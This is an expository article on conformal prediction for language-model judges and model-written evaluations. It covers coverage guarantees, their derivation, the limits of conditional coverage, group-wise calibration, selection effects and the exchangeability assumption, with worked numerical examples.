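# Conformal prediction guarantees for model-generated evaluations and the exchangeability they rest on

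## Conformal prediction and evaluations produced by models

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to a prediction. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, say one in ten, and gets a set of possible answers instead of a single guess. If the data meet one condition, that set contains the true answer with probability at least 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s for ordinary prediction problems, such as reading handwritten digits. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to language models that grade the output of other language models. Such grades are cheap and now very common, but a model that agrees well with people on average can still give a particular answer a very wrong grade.

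Suppose a company wants to know how good its chatbot's answers are. Having people rate every answer from 1 to 5 costs too much, so the company has a second language model (the judge) rate the answers of the chatbot (the evaluated model). The company also paid for human ratings of 299 answers, so it can see how far the judge's ratings differ from people's on those answers. The judge then gives a 4 to a new answer that no person has rated, and the company wants a range for the rating a person would have given.

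Split conformal prediction, the version in widest use, finds that range by counting. For each of the 299 answers the company writes down the gap between the judge's rating and the human one. Suppose the gaps come out as follows (the figures are invented):

| Gap between judge and human | Answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 1 | 118 | 278 |
| 2 | 16 | 294 |
| 3 | 4 | 298 |
| 4 | 1 | 299 |

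If the company tolerates 10% misses, it looks up the 270th smallest gap. That gap is 1, so the range includes every rating within one point of the judge's 4, from 3 to 5. The rank of 270 comes from the rule ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of answers with human ratings, α is the tolerated probability of a miss, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 300 × 0.9 = 270. With a tolerance of 5%, the rank rises to 285 and the gap to 2, so the range becomes 2 to 5. With 1%, the rank is 297 and the gap is 3, so the range covers the entire scale and excludes no rating.

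The count has to start from the smallest gap. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) defines the threshold as the k-th largest score, although its proof later correctly uses the k-th smallest. If the company followed that definition, its threshold would be the 270th largest gap, which is 0. The range would then contain only the judge's own rating, which differs from the human rating on 46% of the 299 answers.

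The standard names for all this are quickly learned. The 299 answers with known human ratings are the *calibration set*, and the new answer is the test item. The gap is a *nonconformity score*, a number that grows as a candidate label fits an item less well. Other scores are possible, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the same steps for any score and any kind of label. The tolerance α is the *error level*. The ratings that survive, here 3, 4 and 5, form the *prediction set*, and *coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. (Some papers on judges that may decline to answer use "coverage" for the share of items they do answer. That is a different quantity, the acceptance rate.)

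### What the guarantee needs

The only condition on the data is *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, its joint distribution stays the same under every permutation. The company has 300 answers, the 299 plus the new one, each paired with its human rating. If the pairs are exchangeable, an observer who sees all 300 without knowing which came last can only guess, with one chance in 300 of being right. The new answer's gap is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the coverage guarantee follows by counting.

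Independent draws from one fixed population (independent and identically distributed, or IID, data) are exchangeable, and so are items picked at random without replacement from a finite pool, such as last month's chat logs. But if the 299 answers all dealt with billing and the new one deals with medication, the observer can make a very good guess at which one is new, and the proof of the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

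Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because the company needs no model of its data, though the term is easily taken to mean more than it does. The ratings need not follow a bell curve or any other named distribution. The calibration set need not be large either, since, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the result holds at every sample size.

The company also doesn't have to trust the judge, because the guarantee holds even if the judge is poor. Suppose the judge gave every answer a 3. As long as at least 30 of the 299 human ratings were 1s or 5s, the 270th smallest gap would be 2, and every prediction set would run from 1 to 5. Every set would contain the human rating, but the company would learn nothing from them.

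The term does not remove the assumption of exchangeability. Liu writes in the introduction that conformal prediction works without assumptions about the model or the data, but then properly assumes IID data to prove coverage. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, are more careful and state the guarantee only for exchangeable calibration and test data.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the company's situation. Four language models rated 240 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Humans had already rated all the summaries, and the nonconformity score was again the gap between the judge's rating and the human one. Gupta and Kumar repeatedly split the summaries at random into a calibration half and a test half, which made the two halves exchangeable.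 With a 90% target, average coverage was at least 90% for all 16 pairings of judge and criterion. The prediction sets contained about three of the five ratings on average for relevance and between 4.76 and 4.99 for fluency, so the guarantee held for fluency mostly because the sets excluded almost no ratings.

### Verdicts and test items

Models produce two different kinds of evaluation. One is the verdict, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a statement that answer A is better than answer B. A judge may also have to pick the best of several responses, in which case the labels are the responses themselves. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem with a prediction set, a shortlist that with high probability contains the response a person would prefer. Safety testing also uses verdicts. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one model holds long conversations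 with the model under test, and a judge then scores each transcript on several dimensions.

Models also write test items. Writing good ones by hand is slow, and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) describes using language models instead, for items ranging from simple yes/no questions to elaborate sentence schemas that took several rounds of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the items highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The practice has since become routine. In Bloom, another Anthropic tool, a researcher describes a behavior, one agent works out what to measure, and a second writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior in the target model. In Petri, models both generate the conversations and judge them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that outside users include the UK AI Security Institute.

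Conformal prediction can handle a judge model's errors more easily than the influence of a model that writes test items. When a judge misrates an answer, the calibration set measures the error as a gap between the judge's rating and the human's. A model that writes test items determines which items exist. The crowdworkers' agreement is good evidence that the labels were right, but much weaker evidence that the items resemble the ones on which somebody will later want to rely, and exchangeability concerns that resemblance.

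### Prediction sets and confidence intervals

A prediction set is meant to contain the label of one new item. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is the error bar usually reported with an average score and is meant to contain a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average human rating over all answers the chatbot might give.

An old data set shows how far apart the two can be. In 1900 students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn with six numbered balls, putting each ball back, and recorded how often ball number 1 came up in every hundred draws. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, take the first 19 of these counts, which have a mean of 16.53 and a standard deviation of 3.32, and ask what the twentieth will be. They use a formula that R. A. Fisher gave in 1935 for data from a normal distribution:

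16.53 ± 2.101 × 3.32 × √(20/19)

The factor 2.101 comes from the t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 9.4 to 23.7. The tutorial gives 9.55 to 23.51 because it leaves out the square root, but both intervals contain the same whole numbers, 10 to 23. The twentieth count was 16.

The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average uses the same ingredients but divides by √19:

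16.53 ± 2.101 × 3.32 / √19

This gives 14.9 to 18.1. The interval contains the true average, 100/6 or about 16.7, but ten of the 19 counts lie outside it, so it would be a very poor forecast of the next count. With a hundred times as many counts, the confidence interval would shrink to roughly a tenth of its width, while the prediction interval would barely change, because the next hundred draws would be just as random.

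Conformal prediction doesn't need the normal distribution that Fisher's formula requires, but the same distinction between estimating an average and predicting a single rating applies. If the company's 299 human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, it knows the chatbot's average rating to within about 0.11 points either way, assuming the answers are a random sample. The company can use that estimate to choose between two chatbots, but not to decide whether the answer with the 4 should go to a human reviewer. It needs the prediction set for that decision, which runs from 3 to 5.

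### Where the method came from

Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, and worked there on how exchangeable and IID data differ in finite sequences. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) recalls that he found the IID assumption too narrow to take seriously until the summer of 1996, when he had long discussions with Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London. Vapnik was working on support vector machines, a technique for separating two classes of examples, and relied on the IID assumption so completely that he often did not mention it. Gammerman gave an early public sketch of the resulting idea in his inaugural lecture, which Vovk dates to December 1997 and Gammerman (2025), in the reprint *Machine Learning*, dates to 1996.

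The first paper, *Learning by Transduction*, followed in 1998. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik wanted to give a level of confidence for each prediction, which support vector machines did not supply. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and typically only a few examples, the support vectors, determine where the boundary runs. They gave the new example each of the two possible labels in turn and looked at the support vectors. Suppose that under one label the new example is a support vector, and only 5% of all the examples are support vectors. If the data are IID, every example is equally likely to be a support vector, so either the label is wrong or something with a 5% chance has happened. The other label then gets 95% confidence. In a trial with 100 handwritten 2s and 7s, the new algorithm made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector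 machine made one error but gave no confidence levels. The paper also showed how to attach a confidence level to the ordinary machine's predictions.

In Angelopoulos and Bates's account, the group, now with Craig Saunders, had the general form of the method by 1999. This form was slow because it refitted the model for every candidate label of every new item. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and colleagues introduced the split version, which fits the model once and calibrates it on separate data. Only this version is practical with a large language model. The company's judge needed no fitting, so all 299 answers could be used for calibration. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which they published with Gammerman in 2005.

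Statisticians in the United States took up the method largely through Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues, whose papers introduced it to many of the people who have since extended it, including Barber and Bates. Language-model researchers adopted it later, and Sheng and colleagues list early uses in multiple-choice question answering and in selecting factually consistent responses. In 2024 Jaehun Jung and colleagues applied a related technique to model judges, accepting a pairwise verdict only when the judge is confident enough. In 2025 Sheng and colleagues applied prediction intervals to judges' 1–5 ratings and compared nine ways of building them. Gupta and Kumar also call their study the first to apply conformal prediction to judges' scores, but it appeared a year later. In 2026 Liu merged the intervals of several judges, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses whether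 an answer is factually correct rather than which answer is preferred.

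## How the coverage guarantee is derived and what it averages over

The company's counting rule is a shortcut for full conformal prediction, an older and slower procedure that tests every possible label in turn. The full procedure shows why the guarantee holds and why it fails when someone treats the calibration items differently from the new item.

### Testing every candidate label

Full conformal prediction starts from n items with known labels, a new item without one, an error level α, and a nonconformity score that measures how badly one labelled item fits a whole collection of them. The score has to be symmetric, meaning that the order of the collection makes no difference. The procedure is:

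1. Pick a candidate label for the new item and add the item, with that label, to the n others.
2. Compute the score of each of the n + 1 items against the enlarged collection.
3. Count the scores that are at least as large as the new item's, including its own, and divide by n + 1. This is the candidate's p-value.
4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than α, and go on to the next one.

In an example small enough to work by hand, ratings run from 0 to 100 and the judge is generous. On four answers, the human rating minus the judge's rating was −12, −9, −7 and −4. The judge gives a fifth answer 60, and the company tolerates 20% misses. An answer's score is how far its difference is from the average difference over all five answers.

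| Candidate rating | Its difference | Average of all five | Its score | Scores of the other four | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −15 | −9.4 | 5.6 | 2.6, 0.4, 2.4, 5.4 | 0.2 | drop |
| 46 | −14 | −9.2 | 4.8 | 2.8, 0.2, 2.2, 5.2 | 0.4 | keep |
| 52 | −8 | −8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0, 1.0, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.0 | keep |
| 58 | −2 | −6.8 | 4.8 | 5.2, 2.2, 0.2, 2.8 | 0.4 | keep |
| 59 | −1 | −6.6 | 5.6 | 5.4, 2.4, 0.4, 2.6 | 0.2 | drop |

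The prediction set runs from 46 to 58. It excludes the judge's rating of 60 because the score corrects for the judge's tendency to rate too high.

The guarantee is lost if the average is taken from the four known answers alone. That average is −8, and allowing the new answer to be as far from it as the farthest of the four gives an interval of 48 to 56. This method is quicker and the interval is narrower, but the four known answers helped to determine the average and so lie closer to it than a new answer would. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) uses nearly the same example to show how a calculation can destroy exchangeability.

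### The split procedure

Split conformal prediction avoids the recomputation by fitting the score, including any correction for the judge's generosity, on separate labelled items. The remaining steps are the ones the company followed with its 299 answers. The method computes the scores of the n calibration items and sets the threshold to the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, or to infinity if k is larger than n. The prediction set contains every candidate label whose score is at most the threshold.

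Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is a special case of the full procedure in which an item's score doesn't depend on the other calibration items. Items used for fitting can't also be used for calibration, which tends to make the prediction sets wider.

Suppose the company has only 19 human ratings, again on the scale from 0 to 100. The gaps between the judge's scores and the human ratings, from smallest to largest, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26, 31 and 44. The judge then gives a new answer a score of 52.

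| Error level α | Rank k | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 31 | 21 to 83 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 44 | 8 to 96 |
| 0.04 | 20 | infinite | 0 to 100 |

At an error level of 0.04, the rule uses the 20th smallest gap, but there are only 19 gaps, so the interval covers the whole scale. The p-values give the same result. Even a candidate with a larger gap than all 19 calibration answers has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, which is above 0.04, so the company can't exclude any candidate. In general, excluding any label requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration items, which is 9 for α = 0.10, 24 for 0.04 and 99 for 0.01.

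### Why the rank determines the coverage

Let S₁ to Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new item with its true label. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown, but the prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most the threshold.

The company fixed its score function before it looked at any of these items, so if the items are exchangeable, their scores are too. If there are also no ties, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so Sₙ₊₁ has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding each rank from 1 to n + 1.

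The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. If Sₙ₊₁ is below it, then at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁, and its rank among all n + 1 scores is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ is above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at least k + 1. So the coverage is

P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k/(n + 1)

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, this gives

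1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 ratings, the coverage is exactly 18/20 at α = 0.10 and 19/20 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.08 the rank is 19, the same as at α = 0.05, so the company gets 95% coverage when it asked for 92%.

The "+ 1" in the rule matters most in small samples. With 20 calibration items and α = 0.05, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score, which gives coverage of 20/21, or about 95%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, the lowest that covers 95% of the calibration items, and coverage would be 19/21, or about 90%.

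Ties can only raise the coverage. If ties are broken at random, the new score still has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1), in which case the set contains the true label. But the set also contains labels whose scores equal the threshold but are ranked above k by the random tie-breaking. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Among the company's 299 answers, the threshold for 90% coverage was a gap of 1, and 278 answers (93%) had a gap of 1 or less.

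Kuchibhotla restores the upper bound by adding a tiny random number to every score. For the company, about one prediction set in 13 would then shrink to the judge's own rating purely by chance. Coverage would be exactly 90%, but few users are likely to want a set that depends on a random number.

The proof fails if the company uses the calibration ratings for anything else first. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise about an analyst who calibrates two prediction models on the same data and keeps the one with the smaller errors there. Suppose the company does this with two judges on its 19 answers, keeping whichever has the smaller 18th gap. If the judges are equally good and their errors are independent, the coverage falls from 90% to about 86%, because the company has picked the judge that was luckier on those 19 answers. Choosing among several prompts on the calibration set has the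 same effect. The company can avoid this by choosing the judge and the prompt on other data.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, and the stronger assumption that the data are IID would gain little. Vovk describes a result by Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman that one can turn any prediction method that is valid for IID data into a conformal one without losing much precision.

### What a single calibration set delivers

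The 90% is an average over both the calibration set and the new item. If a thousand companies each collected 19 ratings, computed a threshold and predicted one new answer, about 900 of them would get a set that contains the human rating. But a real company collects one calibration set and uses it for thousands of answers. If the judge happened to do unusually well on the 19 calibration answers, the threshold is too small, and fewer than 90% of the sets for those thousands of answers will contain the human rating.

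For IID data without ties, the size of this effect is known exactly. Let F(s) be the probability that a new item's score is at most s. With a given calibration set, the coverage is F evaluated at the threshold. The values F(S₁) to F(Sₙ) behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean m is k/(n + 1), the same figure as in the rank proof, and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). For α = 0.10:

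| Calibration items | Rank k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 6% |
| 299 | 270 | 0.900 | 0.017 | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.001% |

So although the guarantee holds at every sample size, a company with 19 ratings has a one in five chance of getting less than 85% coverage, and it won't find out unless it collects more human ratings. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. Gupta and Kumar's coverage figures for judges are also averages over many random splits, so they don't show how far a single split can fall short.

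A company that wants more certainty about its coverage can set the threshold at a higher-ranked calibration score. With 100 calibration items, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage for about 98% of calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) gives both an exact condition for this kind of guarantee and a simpler formula, which lowers the error level α by √(−ln δ / 2n). Here n is the number of calibration items and δ is the acceptable chance that a calibration set gives less than the target coverage. The simpler formula is crude, since for n = 100 and δ = 0.05 it would lower α by 0.12, which is impossible if α starts at 0.10.

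These results need IID data; exchangeability alone isn't enough. Suppose only 20 answers exist and the company picks 19 of them at random for calibration. The data are exchangeable and the coverage is 90%. Once the 19 are picked, only one answer is left, and the prediction set either contains its rating or doesn't. The coverage given the calibration set is therefore 100% nine times out of ten and zero otherwise.

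Full conformal prediction can concentrate its errors on a small share of data sets, even when the data are IID. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which nearly all the errors fall on about 10% of data sets, and on those the procedure misses every new item. They don't expect the scores used in practice to do this, but the example rules out a general guarantee for a single data set, which is possible for split conformal prediction.

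The guarantee also applies to one new item at a time. If the company predicts the ratings of ten answers from its 19 calibration ratings, the chance that all ten sets are right is 42%. It would be 35% if the ten errors were independent, but the sets share one threshold and so tend to be right or wrong together. To be 90% sure of all ten at once, the company can set α to 0.01 for each, which requires at least 99 calibration ratings.

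### Coverage for an individual answer

Averaging over new items hides differences between them. Suppose that 239 of the company's 299 calibration answers dealt with billing and 60 with medication, and that the judge was much worse at medication:

| Gap between judge and human | Billing | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 14 |
| 1 | 90 | 28 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The common threshold of 1 covers 236 of the 239 billing answers, or 99%, but only 42 of the 60 medication answers, or 70%. The overall guarantee still holds, but it does not apply to medication answers taken separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

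90% coverage for each individual answer, whatever it is about, would be much better. Building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can provide this for all data distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

If a method had 90% coverage for every individual answer under every distribution, its set for any answer would have to contain each possible rating at least 90% of the time. Given any answer and any rating, say a 2, we can alter the population slightly so that the next item has a one-in-a-million chance of being this answer, and people always rate it 2. The method must also work for the altered population, so its set for this answer must contain a 2 at least 90% of the time there. But 299 calibration items from the altered population have at most a 0.03% chance of including this answer. When they don't include it, they are ordinary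 draws from the original population, and the method cannot tell the two populations apart. Its set for this answer must therefore contain a 2 at least 89.97% of the time in the original population too. Replacing one in a million with ever smaller probabilities brings this figure up to 90%.

The same argument works for any other rating. Each of the five ratings therefore belongs to the set at least 90% of the time, and the set contains at least 4.5 of the five on average. Returning the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would do as well, without using any data. For labels on an unbounded numerical scale, the expected length of the interval is infinite even under well-behaved distributions, because the method has to allow for strange ones.

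The theorem strictly applies only to items that never recur exactly. A chatbot's answers are finite strings, so each has some small probability p of turning up. The argument then shows that the set contains any given rating with probability at least 1 − α − np, which is hardly better unless the same answer comes up often. Researchers can either accept a weaker guarantee or assume that similar items have similar label distributions. Under that assumption, as Barber and colleagues note, conditional coverage is achievable in the limit of large samples.

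Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, which is coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, such as every group that includes 10% of patients. A trivial way to meet it is to run an ordinary method at error level αδ. Even if all the errors fell within one such group, the error rate there would be at most α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. The requirement is demanding because it covers every possible subgroup of that size, including one made up largely of cases the method gets wrong. With α and δ both at 0.10, the company would need 99% sets, and at that level its set for an answer rated 4 covered the whole scale.

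*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that researchers have also proved comparable impossibility results for the mean and median label of an individual item. Constructing an interval for the average rating that many people would give to one answer therefore does not easily avoid the problem.

### Calibrating each group separately

The company can easily get coverage for a few groups that it names in advance by sorting the calibration answers into those groups and computing a separate threshold for each. For the 239 billing answers, the threshold is the ⌈240 × 0.9⌉ = 216th smallest gap, which is 1. For the 60 medication answers, it is the ⌈61 × 0.9⌉ = 55th smallest, which is 2. These thresholds give each group coverage of at least 90%. If the judge gives a 4, the set is 3 to 5 for a billing answer and 2 to 5 for a medication answer.

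This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The earlier proof applies within each group because if all the items are exchangeable, so are the items in any one group. The company has to define the groups without looking at the calibration scores. It can also choose a different error level for each group, which Vovk recommends when some errors do more harm than others. His example is spam filtering, where losing a real email is usually worse than letting spam through.

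The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration items. With 60 medication answers, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of nearly 0.04, compared with 0.017 for the full 299. Sixty answers are also too few for an error level of 0.01, because prediction sets at that level can't exclude any score with fewer than 99 calibration answers. If the company also divided medication answers by drug and user age, most groups would soon have fewer than nine answers, and their prediction sets would cover the whole scale even at α = 0.10.

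Groups can also depend on the label. The company may care most about catching answers that people would rate 1. To decide whether a new answer's prediction set should include a 1, it compares the new answer only with calibration answers that people rated 1, and it does the same for each of the other ratings. At least 90% of the answers that people would rate 1 then get a set that contains a 1. But if only six of the 299 calibration answers have that rating, every set will contain a 1, because six answers are too few to rule it out.

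### Choosing items after seeing their sets

Few people pay equal attention to every prediction set. Suppose a method with 90% coverage returns the whole rating scale for 80% of the answers and a shorter set for the other 20%. A set that contains every rating can't miss, so all the misses are among the shorter sets. If 10% of all sets miss, half of the shorter ones are wrong. A company that ignores the full-scale sets and acts only on the shorter ones would have a 50% error rate, even though the method still has 90% coverage overall.

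*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a similar result from Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès's analysis of a drug-discovery data set. The error level was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active", which identified the compounds of interest, were wrong.

The rank proof assumes that the new item is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration items, and selection can break this assumption. A compound picked because its prediction set looks promising has passed a filter that the calibration compounds never went through, and its score may well be higher than most of theirs. Filters that don't involve the sets can cause the same problem. If the company looks only at answers to which the judge gave a 5, and the judge is too generous at the top of the scale, coverage for those answers will be below 90%. Accepting a judge's verdict only when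 the judge is confident is also this kind of selection and needs its own guarantee.

For a fixed filter such as "the judge gave a 5", the company can calibrate separately on the answers that pass. Jin and Ren extend this idea to filters that depend on all the data, such as "the ten answers with the highest ratings this week". Their method puts each calibration item in the new item's place, applies the filter again, and keeps the calibration item only if the selection would have come out the same way. The resulting prediction sets have coverage of at least 1 − α given that the filter picked the new item. The method requires a filter that can be reapplied and that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration items, so it doesn't apply when an employee scrolls through a thousand prediction sets and picks out the most worrying ones.

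Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, instead control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of wrong sets among those the user reports, counted as zero if there are none. Their procedure makes the sets slightly larger and reports only those that are still informative, for instance because they exclude at least one label. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, derive the best rule for choosing which sets to report if all the probabilities were known, then adjust it so that it controls the false coverage rate with finite data.

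The false coverage rate is useful to a company that reports many sets at once, but it gives little protection for a single answer. Jin and Ren point out that with only one new item, every ordinary conformal set automatically keeps the rate within its target, since the chance that a set is both reported and wrong can't exceed the chance that it is wrong. If the company reports one set in twenty and all of those are wrong, its false coverage rate for a single new item is only 5%.

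## What exchangeability assumes and when it holds

The rank proof, the separate thresholds for groups and the corrections for selection all need the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable. Written out for items Z₁ to Z_N, each an answer together with its human rating, this means that for every permutation π of the numbers 1 to N,

(Z₁, …, Z_N) has the same joint distribution as (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(N))

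Suppose someone draws all five balls, one at a time and without putting any back, from an urn containing three white balls and two black ones. The order white, white, white, black, black has probability 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/10, because the last two draws are certain. The order black, white, black, white, white has probability 2/5 × 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/10. All ten orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because a white first ball lowers the chance of a white second ball from 3/5 to 2/4. If the person put each ball back before the next draw, the draws would be IID, and the chance of white would be 3/5 every time.

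IID data are always exchangeable, because the probability of an IID sequence is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. But exchangeable data need not be IID. Draws from the urn are not, and neither are items that share an unknown influence, as in one of Kuchibhotla's examples. If one person of unknown strictness rates all 300 answers, the ratings are dependent, since they tend to be high together or low together, but they are still exchangeable because no position in the list is special.

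Exchangeable items must all have the same distribution, but sharing a distribution doesn't make items exchangeable. Suppose the new answer comes from the same conversation as the 299th calibration answer, while the other 298 come from separate conversations. Each answer on its own may have the same distribution. But the new answer and the 299th resemble each other in a way no other pair does, and shuffling the answers would break that pattern.

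### De Finetti's theorem

For infinite sequences, exchangeability and IID are almost the same assumption. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in 1929 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of IID sequences, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to much more general data in 1955. In symbols,

P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dπ(F)

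Here F is a distribution for a single item and π gives the weight of each possible F. The sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn F from π and then drawn every item independently from F.

Suppose a judge gives wrong verdicts either 5% or 25% of the time, and both rates are equally plausible. The first verdict is wrong with probability 15%. If it is wrong, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the probability that the second verdict is wrong rises to about 22%. The verdicts are therefore dependent, but only because the error rate is unknown. Over a long run, the share of wrong verdicts settles at 5% or 25%.

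A 90% coverage guarantee for all IID sequences also holds for all infinite exchangeable ones, because their distributions are mixtures of IID distributions, and a mixture of probabilities that are each at least 90% is also at least 90%. Vovk treats the two assumptions as the same, because any event improbable enough under every IID distribution to count as evidence against all of them is just as improbable under every mixture. He adds that not everybody shares this intuition.

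### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem says that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, but this need not hold for finite sequences, which Kolmogorov once told Vovk are the only kind we can see. The smallest example is drawing two balls without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball. The draws are exchangeable and always differ in color. In a mixture of IID sequences, they would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², averaged over the possible chances p of drawing white, and this is never less than 1/2. The two draws also can't be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, because exchangeability would require every pair to differ, and with only two colors, at least two of any three draws must match.

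The gap between exchangeability and IID depends on how varied the data are. If 300 verdicts, exactly 150 of them correct, are put in random order, they are exchangeable. IID verdicts would produce exactly 150 correct ones with a probability of up to 4.6%, so the sequence gives little reason to doubt that they are IID. Vovk's example of an extreme gap is the numbers 1 to 300 in random order. These are also exchangeable, but 300 IID draws would produce each number exactly once with a probability below one in 10¹²⁸.

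The universality result of Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman (2003) shows that assuming IID, rather than only exchangeability, shrinks prediction sets by a limited amount when there are few possible labels. This is because the IID assumption adds only that the collection as a whole should look like independent draws. It adds nothing about the order of the items. To exclude a false rating on that basis, a company would need a collection that looks normal with the true rating and abnormal with the false one, although the two collections differ in one label out of 300. Vovk argues informally that this requires the last item to be special in the true data, which would itself be unusual for IID data.

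Assuming that verdicts are IID, rather than only exchangeable, still brings some gain. In an example adapted from Vovk (2025), *Set and functional prediction*, a judge has been right 299 times in a row. If the verdicts are exchangeable, the chance of 299 correct verdicts followed by an error is at most 1/300. If they are IID, it is at most 1/814. The IID assumption therefore lets us rule out an error on the next verdict at a significance level about 2.7 times as strict.

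The general bound is looser. Consider a method that is valid for IID data, ignores the order of the calibration items, and gives a false label the p-value p. Vovk shows that some conformal method gives that label a p-value of at most

e(m − 1)/δ × G × p^(1 − δ)

Here e is about 2.72, m is the number of possible labels, δ is any number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, and G is a factor that averages at most 1 if the data are IID. With five ratings, G = 1 and the best choice of δ, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes at most 0.027, so the conformal method also excludes the rating at α = 0.05. But for a p-value of 0.01 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. At the error levels most companies would use, there is therefore good reason to expect that conformal prediction loses little, but the bound doesn't prove it. For numerical labels, *Set and functional prediction* proves a similar result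 that holds only on average over the labels, and Vovk leaves open whether anyone can usefully exploit the remaining difference.

### What a claim of 90% commits someone to

Statisticians disagree about what kind of statement exchangeability is, and the disagreement affects what a person who promises 90% coverage has actually promised.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that de Finetti saw exchangeability as a judgement that expresses what the person predicting knows, not as a physical property of the data. In their example, an urn has a fixed but unknown composition that nobody chose at random. A person who considers the order of the draws uninformative will still predict as if it had been chosen at random.

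On this view, an employee who asserts 90% coverage is saying that she knows nothing that sets the new answer apart from the 299 others. A colleague who knows that engineers updated the chatbot last night can disagree without either of them being illogical. As *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) notes, de Finetti did not regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality. He also studied a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, which he saw as a kind of reasoning by analogy. The employee might consider answers exchangeable within the billing group and within the medication group, but not across the two, which is enough to justify a separate threshold for each group.

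Her 90% is also her probability before she sees the calibration ratings. Afterward, her probability that a particular set contains the human rating may be higher or lower.

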